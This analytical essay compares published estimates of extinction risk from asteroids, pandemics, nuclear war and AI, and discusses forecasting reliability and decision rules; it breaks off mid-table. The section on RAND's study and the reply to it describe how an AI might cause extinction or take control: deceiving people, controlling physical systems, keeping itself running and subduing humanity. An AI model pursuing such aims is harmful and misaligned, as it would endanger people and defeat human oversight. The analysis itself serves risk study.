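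Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. Their median predictions were 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. The forecasters also estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined slightly more broadly than before as one that kills 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Nine raised their estimates, 26 lowered them and 30 made no change.

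So the experiment shifted opinion slightly in the direction it should have. But it tested only novices, using models that are now more than a year old. The forecasters said they would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a repeat in 2026 found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet group.

Forecasters also disagreed widely around the 0.3% median in both surveys. In the second survey, a quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. Their forecasts became much closer after they had seen the results and one another's answers. They may have learned from the experiment or just moved towards the group's view.

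*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar figures with a simple model that covers only lone attackers and is based on past cases and expert judgement. If AI gave considerably more science graduates the necessary skills and helped with planning, the yearly chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The report equates this increase to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic on average. Eleven reviewers gave similar medians but were very uncertain.

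All of these forecasts cover epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people or do comparable damage. An epidemic that killed 100,000 would leave more than 99.99% of humanity alive, so even a firm yearly risk of 1.5% wouldn't determine the risk of extinction. Estimating the extinction risk from these forecasts would require another guess like Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000.

### Whether AI-assisted deaths count twice

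As with a nuclear strike planned with AI, deaths from a pandemic that someone starts with AI could count as AI risk, pandemic risk or both. In *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*, Ortutay and Chan (2026) include an unstoppable disease designed by AI among the ways researchers fear the technology could wipe out humanity, but a list of biological risks could include the same event. The Federation of American Scientists argues in *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI changes existing categories of risk as well as adding a new one.

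Forecasters need a rule for such cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which leading AI models forecast disasters. It defines an AI catastrophe as one in which AI was the "proximate cause", or immediate cause. On a strict reading, this covers a pathogen released by an AI acting alone, but not one released by a terrorist who got advice from a chatbot. Yet the dashboard lists human-caused epidemics among its AI-related incidents.

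Another rule assigns to AI the share of the risk that would disappear without it. Suppose AI raises the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Removing AI would eliminate 80% of that 1.5% risk, and removing the people who cause epidemics would eliminate all of it. Both shares are correct, but they add up to 180%, so this rule can't divide the deaths between the two headings.

The chance of an AI catastrophe or an engineered pandemic is the sum of the two chances minus the chance of an event that is both. In the 2008 poll, the median estimates of extinction risk were 5% for AI and 2% for engineered pandemics. For someone who held both estimates, the total could be anywhere from 5%, if every such pandemic also counted as an AI catastrophe, to 7%, if none did. The poll doesn't show where in that range the total falls.

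Someone deciding whether a measure is worthwhile can count every death it would prevent, whether the death would be classed under AI or pandemics. Tabarrok (2026) argues along these lines in *Pandemic Preparation is AI Safety* that the risk from AI makes preparing for pandemics more valuable. Preparation that works against a natural outbreak may also help against one started by an AI system or its user.

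Estimating risks under separate headings can also leave some deaths out. XPT's specialists gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for pandemics overall, but the two groups gave similar estimates for the specific routes they were asked about, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states. Williams suggests that the specialists may have been thinking of routes the questions didn't cover, including an AI deliberately releasing a pathogen.

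## Putting the three kinds of estimate side by side

Three sources each give figures for asteroids, pandemics and AI: the 2015 report, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and the XPT forecasting tournament of 2022. All three give higher figures for engineered pandemics than for natural ones, and Ord and the XPT forecasters give still higher figures for AI. But the figures describe different events over different periods, and the evidence behind them ranges from counts of asteroids to a conference poll.

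The tournament's figures below come from summaries that Hadshar and Williams each wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Danger | 2015 report: infinite impact within 100 years | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | XPT: fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.00013%; published estimates based largely on counts | 0.0001%; counts plus his judgement about survival | 0.0043% for natural hazards as a group; superforecasters' median judgement |
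| Natural pandemics | 0.0001%; published estimates, mostly for milder outbreaks | 0.01%; his judgement, informed by history | 0.0018%; superforecasters' median judgement |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.01%; a conference poll and other published estimates | 3.3%; his judgement | 0.01%; superforecasters' median judgement |
| AI | 0-10%; a conference poll and a blog discussion | 10%; his judgement | 0.38% (superforecasters) and 3% (AI experts); median judgements |

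XPT has no separate figure for asteroids. Its natural hazards category evidently excludes disease, because the superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and the whole category only a 0.05% chance.

Ord's asteroid figure is consistent with the impact rate he uses. He puts the chance of an impact by an asteroid larger than 1 km at 1 in 120,000 per century and the chance of an existential catastrophe from asteroids at about 1 in 1,000,000. He therefore seems to think that roughly one such impact in eight would ruin humanity's future.

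The estimates differ most for engineered pandemics, where Ord's figure is 330 times the other two. Williams gives two more estimates that fall in between. Seven biorisk specialists in XPT put extinction from engineered and natural pathogens together at 1.01%. The forecasting site Metaculus gave 0.17% in 2021 for any biological disaster that killed more than 95% of people, a much easier condition to meet than extinction. Differences in definition therefore can't explain why the Metaculus figure is lower, and seven specialists are too few to settle the disagreement.

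Ord and the superforecasters roughly agree about how nuclear war compares with natural hazards, but not about how AI compares with nuclear war. Ord considers nuclear war 10 times as dangerous as natural hazards, and the superforecasters consider it 17 times as dangerous. Ord considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war (10% against 0.1%), while the superforecasters consider it about 5 times as dangerous (0.38% against 0.074%). Hadshar's statement that they agree about the ratios between risks, if not about their absolute size, is therefore too general.

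### What has to match

Two cells are comparable only if they describe the same event over the same period and their sources assign deaths to causes in the same way.

Which of two dangers ranks higher can depend on how many deaths the question requires. XPT's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI a 2.13% chance, but they thought AI much more likely to cause extinction. Ord's event is broader than XPT's because he counts anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A world in which billions of people live permanently under the control of machines could therefore count towards his 10% but not towards XPT's 0.38% or 3%.

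An estimate for one period is easy to convert to another when the risk is steady. The superforecasters put the probability of extinction from natural hazards at 0.0004% by 2030, 0.0014% by 2050 and 0.0043% by 2100, which is about 0.00005% a year in each case. Over 100 years, the probability would be 0.0055%, about half of Ord's 0.01% for all natural hazards and 34 times the 2015 report's combined figure for asteroids and supervolcanoes.

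The same conversion fails for AI because the superforecasters' yearly chance of extinction isn't constant. Their figures were 0.0001% by 2030, 0.03% by 2050 and 0.38% by 2100, so the yearly chance in the second half of the century is more than 500 times what it is before 2030. If that later rate continued until 2120, the total would be about 0.5%, a twentieth of Ord's estimate. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement about the risk or from Ord's broader definition, rather than from the extra 20 years.

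The ranking of risks can also depend heavily on the deadline. The superforecasters considered natural hazards four times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but considered AI 88 times as likely as natural hazards to do so by 2100.

### What the range does to a ranking

The 2015 range for AI runs from below the report's asteroid figure to about 77,000 times that figure, so a person who treats the range as an imprecise probability cannot rank the two dangers.

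Anyone who averages over the possibilities can usually rank the risks, because a small chance of a large risk outweighs a tiny risk. Suppose a sceptic is 99.9% sure that AI poses no danger and gives the remaining 0.1% to the view that the risk is 10%. The sceptic's overall probability is 0.001 × 10%, or 0.01%, about 77 times the asteroid figure. To rank AI below asteroids, the sceptic would have to give the 10% view less than a 1 in 77,000 chance. If that view put the risk at 1% instead, the chance would have to be less than 1 in 7,700.

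Most published estimates are far above that limit. Hadshar reports that XPT participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. The best fifth of the superforecasters on this measure gave a median estimate of 0.088% for AI by 2100. That is less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters, but 20 times the tournament's figure for natural hazards. The lowest estimate Hadshar lists, by a writer named Fodor, is 0.0005% by 2120. This is nearly four times the 2015 asteroid figure, but well below Ord's and XPT's figures for natural hazards as a group.

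An obvious objection is that this reasoning works for any danger someone can imagine. A stranger might claim there is a 10% risk that a signal from aliens will destroy civilisation this century. A listener who gives that claim at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right must put the risk at 1 in 10,000 or more. He then has to rank alien signals above asteroids, even though the Moon's craters are evidence that asteroid impacts happen.

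One reply is that few imagined dangers can be given so high a probability. Civilisation can end only once, so if each imagined danger had a 0.01% chance of being the one that ends it, 10,000 of them would make the end certain. Pamlin and Armstrong allowed 0.1% for all the dangers that nobody has thought of or that look far-fetched, which leaves room for only ten at 0.01% each. Most invented dangers must therefore get far less than 1 chance in 1,000, and a higher estimate needs some evidence. For AI, the evidence includes systems that already work, companies that are trying to make them much more capable, and a large survey of researchers whose median estimate was 5%. None of this measures the risk, but there is no similar evidence for the alien signal.

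Another reply is that a danger isn't larger than others just because it has been measured. Astronomers lowered the estimated chance of a large impact this century by finding most of the big asteroids and establishing that they would miss Earth. Nobody has yet done anything comparable for AI, so the lack of a measurement is no reason to treat AI as the smaller danger.

These replies answer only part of the complaint. The ranking depends on whether a credence is above or below 1 in 77,000, and few people can tell such small credences apart. When the college graduates answered in odds, their estimate fell 750,000-fold, which is more than the gap between the top of the AI range and the asteroid figure. The ranking is reliable for someone with definite reasons to put AI at 1% or even 0.1%, but if someone picked 1 in 1,000 because it sounded suitably small, the ranking may reflect only which small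 number came to mind.

### From disaster to extinction

Dividing the 2015 report's figure for infinite impact by its figure for infinite threshold gives the chance that a disaster that reaches the threshold goes on to have infinite impact. Dividing the XPT superforecasters' median for extinction by their median for catastrophe is a similar calculation, but the result is only a rough guide to what a typical forecaster thinks.

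| Danger | 2015 report: infinite impact as a share of infinite threshold | XPT: extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemics | 0.002% | 0.18% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1% | 1.3% |
| Asteroids (in XPT, all natural hazards) | 1.3% | 8.6% |
| AI | 100% | 18% |

In both columns, the estimate for AI is the highest and the estimate for natural pandemics is the lowest, but the AI estimate is 50,000 times the natural pandemic estimate in the 2015 report and about 100 times in XPT.

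In the 2015 report, the top of the AI range is 1,000 times the asteroid figure at the threshold level. An AI disaster is then 77 times as likely as an asteroid disaster to lead to the worst outcome, which produces the full 77,000-fold gap. For pandemics, by contrast, the top of the AI range is only twice as high at the threshold level (10% against 5%). Almost all of the final 100,000-fold gap comes from the assumption that an AI disaster always leads to the worst outcome, while a pandemic does so once in 50,000 times.

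Changing that one assumption to XPT's 18% lowers the top of the AI range from 10% to 1.8%. Using the 1% that the 2015 report implies for synthetic biology lowers it to 0.1%, which is still about 770 times the asteroid figure. Using the report's ratio for pandemics lowers it to 0.0002%, roughly the same as the asteroid figure.

There are good reasons for the low ratio for natural pandemics. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes how a natural disease could be the main cause of human extinction, though he thinks one could contribute alongside other disasters. Still, 1 in 50,000 is very precise for an event that nobody has a model of. If the 5% threshold figure were right, Ord's 0.01% for natural pandemics would give a ratio of about 1 in 500.

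### RAND's attempt to find a way to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a study that bears directly on the 100%. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer, who led the study, recalls that forecasters often gave a 0 to 10% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and that the team doubted whether such predictions were useful. The team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, instead asked whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could succeed. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. They tried to disprove this by considering nuclear weapons, diseases and changes to the climate.

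Nuclear weapons did not meet the test for causing human extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads at the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Similarly, in one model that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, a war between Russia and the United States kills more than five billion people, which would leave about three billion alive.

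Disease seemed more likely to disprove the hypothesis. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected. The AI would then have to reach isolated communities and kill the survivors. According to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. They did consider the mass production of extremely powerful greenhouse gases a true extinction threat, because it could make the Earth too hot to live on, but they were unsure what AI would contribute.

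In all three scenarios, an AI would need the aim of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and a way to keep running without people to maintain it. The last requirement is a serious obstacle at present, because the power stations and data centres AI depends on would stop soon after their operators died. The researchers concluded that extinction isn't plausible in any of the scenarios unless someone or something deliberately tries to cause it.

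If that is right, 100% is too high for AI disasters in general. A war that starts because an AI misreads a radar signal, or a failure of power grids run by AI, could kill a very large number of people without anyone wanting humanity to end. Suppose a quarter of AI disasters at the threshold level involve an AI or a person trying to cause extinction, and half of those attempts succeed. The chance that a disaster at that level leads to extinction is then 12.5%, not far from XPT's 18%, and the top of the 2015 range becomes 1.25%. Both fractions are invented, and RAND gives no figures for either. Some people have wanted something close to extinction. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members, and tried to make a weapon out of anthrax.

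RAND's conclusion about intention is open to question, though. Some XPT forecasters argued that an AI might use up resources that people need, or cool the planet to suit itself, without being hostile to humanity. The RAND team thought nobody could change the climate that much by accident, because people would notice and intervene, so the work would have to be hidden. This argument is convincing while people can still intervene, but an AI that had already taken control would not need to hide what it was doing.

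In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) centres its reply on this point, arguing that those who seize power seldom need to kill many people. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or roughly 0.01% of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means it chose and at its own pace. The Observatory also objects that RAND tried to predict the methods of something much cleverer than its researchers, and gave no reason why such an AI would limit itself to three methods.

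One reader of the reply complained that it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of killing everyone. Both sides have a point, but their points apply to different columns of the first table. XPT's figures cover extinction by 2100, so an AI that takes control in 2090 and wipes out humanity in 2150 doesn't count. RAND's findings are a reason to lower those figures somewhat. Ord's 10% includes a permanent loss of control, which RAND didn't study. The Rotterdam comparison shows that the number of deaths is a poor measure of how difficult a takeover would be, but it isn't strong evidence that an AI could take control, since the Dutch surrendered to an invading army that was already winning.

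The 2015 report's "infinite impact" category falls between the two. It includes a collapse into lasting misery, so it would cover some AI takeovers but not those that left people more comfortable. RAND's study suggests that the 100% is an upper limit, but it gives no reason to go as low as the 0.002% for pandemics, because an AI, unlike a virus, could look for survivors.

### When the calculation may be wrong

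The asteroid figure, used so far as a fixed point, also deserves some suspicion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg warned that a calculated risk is only as good as the argument behind it, which can fail in three ways: the underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake. Their main example was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, for which physicists had calculated tiny chances of a global disaster.

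If A means that the argument behind a figure is sound and X is the disaster, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A).

Scientists normally report only P(X given A). This is usually adequate when the probability is a few per cent, but not when it is one in a million.

For asteroids, P(X given A) is 0.00013%, the figure from the 2015 report. The other two values have to be guessed, so the table gives the overall risk for several guesses.

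| Chance that the calculation is flawed | If the true risk is then 0.001% | If the true risk is then 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00014% | 0.00023% |
| 10% | 0.00022% | 0.0011% |
| 50% | 0.00057% | 0.0051% |

The right-hand column uses the report's figure for infinite threshold, as though every impact that could start a collapse ended civilisation. In that column, a 10% chance of a flaw makes the overall risk more than eight times the published figure. Once the chance of a flaw passes about 1.3%, the possible flaw contributes more to the overall risk than the calculation does.

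A serious flaw is easily that likely. *12 Risks* puts impacts by asteroids 3 km across at one every million years. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), which RAND wrote for the US government, puts them at about one every ten million years. At least one of these figures is wrong by a factor of three or more. Impact frequency is the part of the estimate that comes from counting, and the chance that an impact would kill everyone is much less certain.

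The calculation could just as well overstate the risk, and the surveys that have found most of the large asteroids suggest that it does. But errors in the two directions don't cancel out. If the true risk is zero, the published figure is too high by 0.00013 percentage points, whereas a true risk of 0.01% would make it too low by 0.00987 points, or 76 times as much.

The rate of impacts by asteroids of 1 km or more, about 0.02% per century, sets a ceiling on the asteroid estimate. Anyone whose average for AI is above 0.02% can rank AI above asteroids without relying on the 0.00013% estimate. Ord and both groups in XPT are well above the ceiling, but the sceptic with a 1 in 1,000 credence, whose average is 0.01%, is below it.

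The same formula applies to arguments that AI is harmless. Someone may be 99% sure that a careful proof that AI could never cause an existential catastrophe is sound. If the risk is 10% when the proof is flawed, the overall risk is 0.1%. AI risk has no ceiling like the one for asteroids, so a reassuring argument about AI has to be extremely reliable to bring the overall figure down to the level of the asteroid risk.

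### How official assessments handle the comparison

In 2022 the US Congress ordered the government to assess global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security assigned the work to a research centre run by RAND. Willis and colleagues covered six hazards and described the likelihood of each in whatever terms the evidence allowed. Their entries for five of the hazards are below.

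| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | Once every 10 million years or so | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | Once every 15,000 years or so | Clear evidence of past eruptions, but an incomplete record |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
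| Severe pandemic | No number | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for engineered ones |
| AI | No number; "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

The entries aren't comparable with one another, and Willis and colleagues don't claim they are. A supereruption every 15,000 years means a 0.67% chance per century, over 300 times the 2015 report's threshold figure for supervolcanoes. But RAND counted all such eruptions, while Pamlin and Armstrong counted only those that could start the collapse of civilisation. The range for nuclear war is even wider than 0-10%, though nuclear weapons certainly exist and work.

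Their report explains why they don't focus on probabilities. They placed the hazards on a chart according to how far the consequences would spread and how good the evidence is, rather than ranking them by likelihood. They also charted different forms of a hazard separately, with natural pandemics apart from intentional ones, and the effects of AI on existing dangers apart from an artificial general intelligence with the wrong goals. This preserves what Pamlin tried to convey with his three ratings, and since there is no percentage for AI, nobody can copy one without the warning attached.

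As a result, a reader can't tell whether the authors think the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten or one in a million. They did expect the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay the same or fall over the next decade and the other risks, including AI, to grow, but they were too uncertain about AI to say by how much. Their table of ways to reduce each risk lists measures for responding to and recovering from nearly every hazard. The entry for AI is "not applicable" because nobody knows what people would be recovering from.

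The British government's *National Risk Register*, the public version of its internal National Security Risk Assessment, rates dangers to the United Kingdom by likelihood and impact.

The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts a pandemic first among the most significant risks. According to BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), the register gives a pandemic a potentially catastrophic impact and a high likelihood, the same ratings as a failure of the water supply. These ratings are consistent with the tiny figures for pandemics in the first table, because a pandemic can be a catastrophe for Britain while leaving more than 99% of humanity alive.

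The British assessment treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. The government added seven risks in 2026, including interference in the democratic process and several cyber threats. Defence Online (2026) reports that the update describes AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a parliamentary question about whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk", according to the record in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

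The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 medium- and long-term problems, while the register concentrates on acute risks. This division makes sense for a slow change such as an ageing population, but it suits AI less well, because a loss of control could develop over years and then become an emergency within days. The division also means that in 2025 the general danger from AI was not on the list of acute events that a reader could compare with a pandemic.

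A commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* did the reverse in October 2026, giving numbers for AI but none for asteroids. Anderson (2026) reports in *Is The World Ending?* that the commission took its AI figures from XPT, 0.4% from the superforecasters and 3% from the specialists, so forecasts made before the release of ChatGPT were still in use four years later. The commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but left them out of its 17 threats because it considered them too unlikely to matter before 2100.

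Most of those threats are on the list because the commission expects each to cause the loss of at least a billion years of healthy life by 2100. If extinction made each of eight billion people lose 40 healthy years, the total loss would be 320 billion years. On that rough assumption, a 0.4% chance of extinction from AI means an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, just over the commission's threshold. The 2015 report's asteroid figure gives about 400,000 years. Even a 0.01% asteroid risk would mean an expected loss of 32 million years, a small fraction of the roughly 500 million lost to COVID-19.

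## Whether and how such ranges should guide decisions

Calculating an expected loss from a 0.4% chance of extinction makes sense only if the 0.4% is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no such figure for AI is good enough to base public policy on. The two computer scientists object to governments using these forecasts, not to academics or companies making them, because governments have to justify what they do to people who disagree. They think a forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing the probability from a theory, or by showing a record of good judgement. In their view, none of these works for AI.

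### Narayanan and Kapoor's premises

An insurer can price a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. People estimating the risk from AI have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps estimate the main unknowns, which are how likely people are to build superintelligent AI and how likely they are to lose control of it.

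They concede that this is a matter of degree, since no event has a single correct reference class. Forecasters sometimes do well without an obvious one. Metaculus forecasters raised the probability of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. But an invasion is a far more ordinary event than extinction, so this is only mildly encouraging. A better reply is that nobody can avoid making a comparison. A minister who ignores AI because earlier technologies didn't kill everyone has also chosen a reference class, which may fit AI no better than the extinct mammals do.

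With a good enough theory, people can estimate a probability without past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a burglar at two-thirds because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid estimates also rely partly on theory. Researchers use data from nuclear weapons tests to help calculate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. For AI, some people predict when machines will match humans by estimating how much computation a brain performs. Even a correct prediction of that date wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the machines.

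This premise is mostly correct, but governments seldom have such a theory for the dangers they spend money on. Nobody can deduce the probability of nuclear war, yet states still pay for hotlines and arms inspections. A rough model can also be useful even when its final estimate is unreliable. A government could try to make one of Carlsmith's six steps less likely without trusting the overall probability he calculates from them.

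Forecasters' track records provide little evidence about how well they predict rare events or distant dates. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules hardly penalize people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, while G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower than that. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would outscore G under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that a habit of overestimating such risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

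The numbers are this large partly because F and G answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference between them. If they answered the same questions, they would need about 100,000 under the logarithmic rule, by a rough calculation. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the rest wouldn't help because F and G agree about them. A tournament made up entirely of such rare events could therefore expose G with about 1,000 questions, which is a lot but not impossible. It still wouldn't show whether skill with rare events in general carries over to AI.

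Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They also argue that the logarithmic scoring rule encourages unsure forecasters to report a figure towards the top of their range, because the penalty for a mistaken zero is infinite. This last reason is weaker. As they acknowledge in a note, the rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of their distribution, which may be well above the median. But the mean is the right figure for calculating an expected loss, so reporting it isn't an exaggeration.

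In "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that governments should reject measures that only a high estimate would justify, above all restrictions on AI development. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject, so anyone proposing a restriction must justify the estimate behind it. They favour policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

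One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in the essay's prediction that restricting AI would increase it. The reader also asked why policies shouldn't have to do more good than harm if the risk is high. This reply seems right. Unreliable estimates between 0.01% and 10% aren't evidence that the risk is 0.01%. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a reasonable view about freedom, but companies that build dangerous systems also impose a risk on people who never agreed to it. That view also gives little reason to oppose measures that restrict nobody, such as paying for research.

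### Other complaints about the numbers

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) responds to Evan Hubinger's post about a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone. She calls such a figure "a hunch with a percent sign", argues that averaging hunches only produces another hunch, and thinks that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. When she wrote, the AI Incident Database had recorded more than 1,600 incidents, including one in which scammers used deepfakes of the Canadian prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

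Shendruk is right that the 10% isn't a measurement. Even if it distracts people, it could still be correct. She also points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and always been wrong, but people can only check a prediction of extinction if it has failed. And she changes the estimate she criticises by paraphrasing Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030". At a steady rate, 10% over a decade is about 4% by 2030, so her version more than doubles his estimate for that period.

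The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, attributes the uncertainty partly to the lack of natural limits on guesses about extinction. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is between ten and a trillion, but nothing comparable stops a guess about the probability of extinction from being wrong by a factor of a million.

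Misplaced humility can also distort estimates. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure about them, so he gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next 50 years. That is about 700 times the scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000. Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can instead make an estimate too low. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, after assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. He probably overlooked that a candidate who survives one stage is more likely to survive the next.

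Basing estimates on data doesn't necessarily make them a better guide to decisions. titotal fitted a power law to the deaths in more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, extended it to cover all of humanity, and got a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model of chemical and biological attacks, which also extends a power law, implies a chance of about 70 in a million over the same period, more than 20,000 times as high. titotal advises against taking the 3 in a billion figure seriously and concludes that estimates of this kind are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

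Even an accurate probability might not be much use. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but gave little thought to what sort of machines would supply it. The forecast could have been perfect and still left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI to be exactly 5% still wouldn't know whether to spend its money on testing models, guarding laboratories or protecting power grids.

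### What the critics propose now

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. They recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. They also warned that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet.

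They now give more weight to rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation called STABL in November. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on those abilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test AI regularly on long, open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents had produced.

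They now describe aligning AI systems as one defence among several, and resilience as the most neglected. They accept that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but criticise people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Tests and resilience are attractive partly because they would be worth having whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. Decision theorists have tried to turn this kind of reasoning into exact rules.

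### Four rules for choosing

*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for making decisions with only a set of probabilities. The simplest alternative is to make a best guess at a single probability and choose the option with the highest expected value, as the philosopher John Broome recommends for climate policy. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) describes the usual worry that the best option at the guessed probability may be disastrous at another probability that the evidence doesn't exclude.

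A cautious person can calculate each option's worst expected outcome across the range of probabilities, then choose the option for which it is least bad. This rule is called MaxMinEU or Γ-maximin. Mogensen and Thorstad object that it depends only on the extremes, so doing well in the middle of the range doesn't count in a policy's favor.

*Maximality* is more permissive. It rejects an option only if some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that the worst-case rule also excludes such options, and that both rules reduce to ordinary expected value when the range is a single number. The weakness of maximality is that one extreme probability can prevent it from rejecting a bad option.

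The last rule is *robust satisficing*. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, describe it as deciding what outcome would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Researchers at RAND developed a computer method based on a similar idea. In a 2000 study, two of them tested a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology and a combination of both in 1,611 possible futures. They looked for policies that did nearly as well as the best one in every future, and mapped the conditions under which the combination was preferable.

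### One budget, four rules

Gowers (2026) makes a simple expected-value argument in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* If mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, they would save more than eight million expected lives. That figure is correct if he means a tenth of a percentage point. If he means a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected saving would be 800,000 lives at a risk of 10% and eight at a risk of one in a million.

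In this example, a government can fund one of three equally expensive programmes. The first cuts the risk of extinction from AI by a tenth of its current level, the second does the same for asteroids, and the third is a health programme that is certain to save 20,000 lives. The government can also split the money between AI and health, with half the effect on each. With 8 billion lives at stake, the AI programme saves 800 million × p expected lives, where p is the current risk of extinction from AI. That risk could be anywhere from one in a million to 10%, while the asteroid risk is 0.00013%, the figure from the 2015 report.

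| Expected lives saved | AI risk of 1 in a million | AI risk of 0.01% | AI risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI programme | 800 | 80,000 | 80 million |
| Asteroid programme | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Health programme | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| AI and health, half each | 10,400 | 50,000 | about 40 million |

The rules lead to different choices:

| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Expected value at one probability | AI if the risk is above 1 in 40,000, health if it is below |
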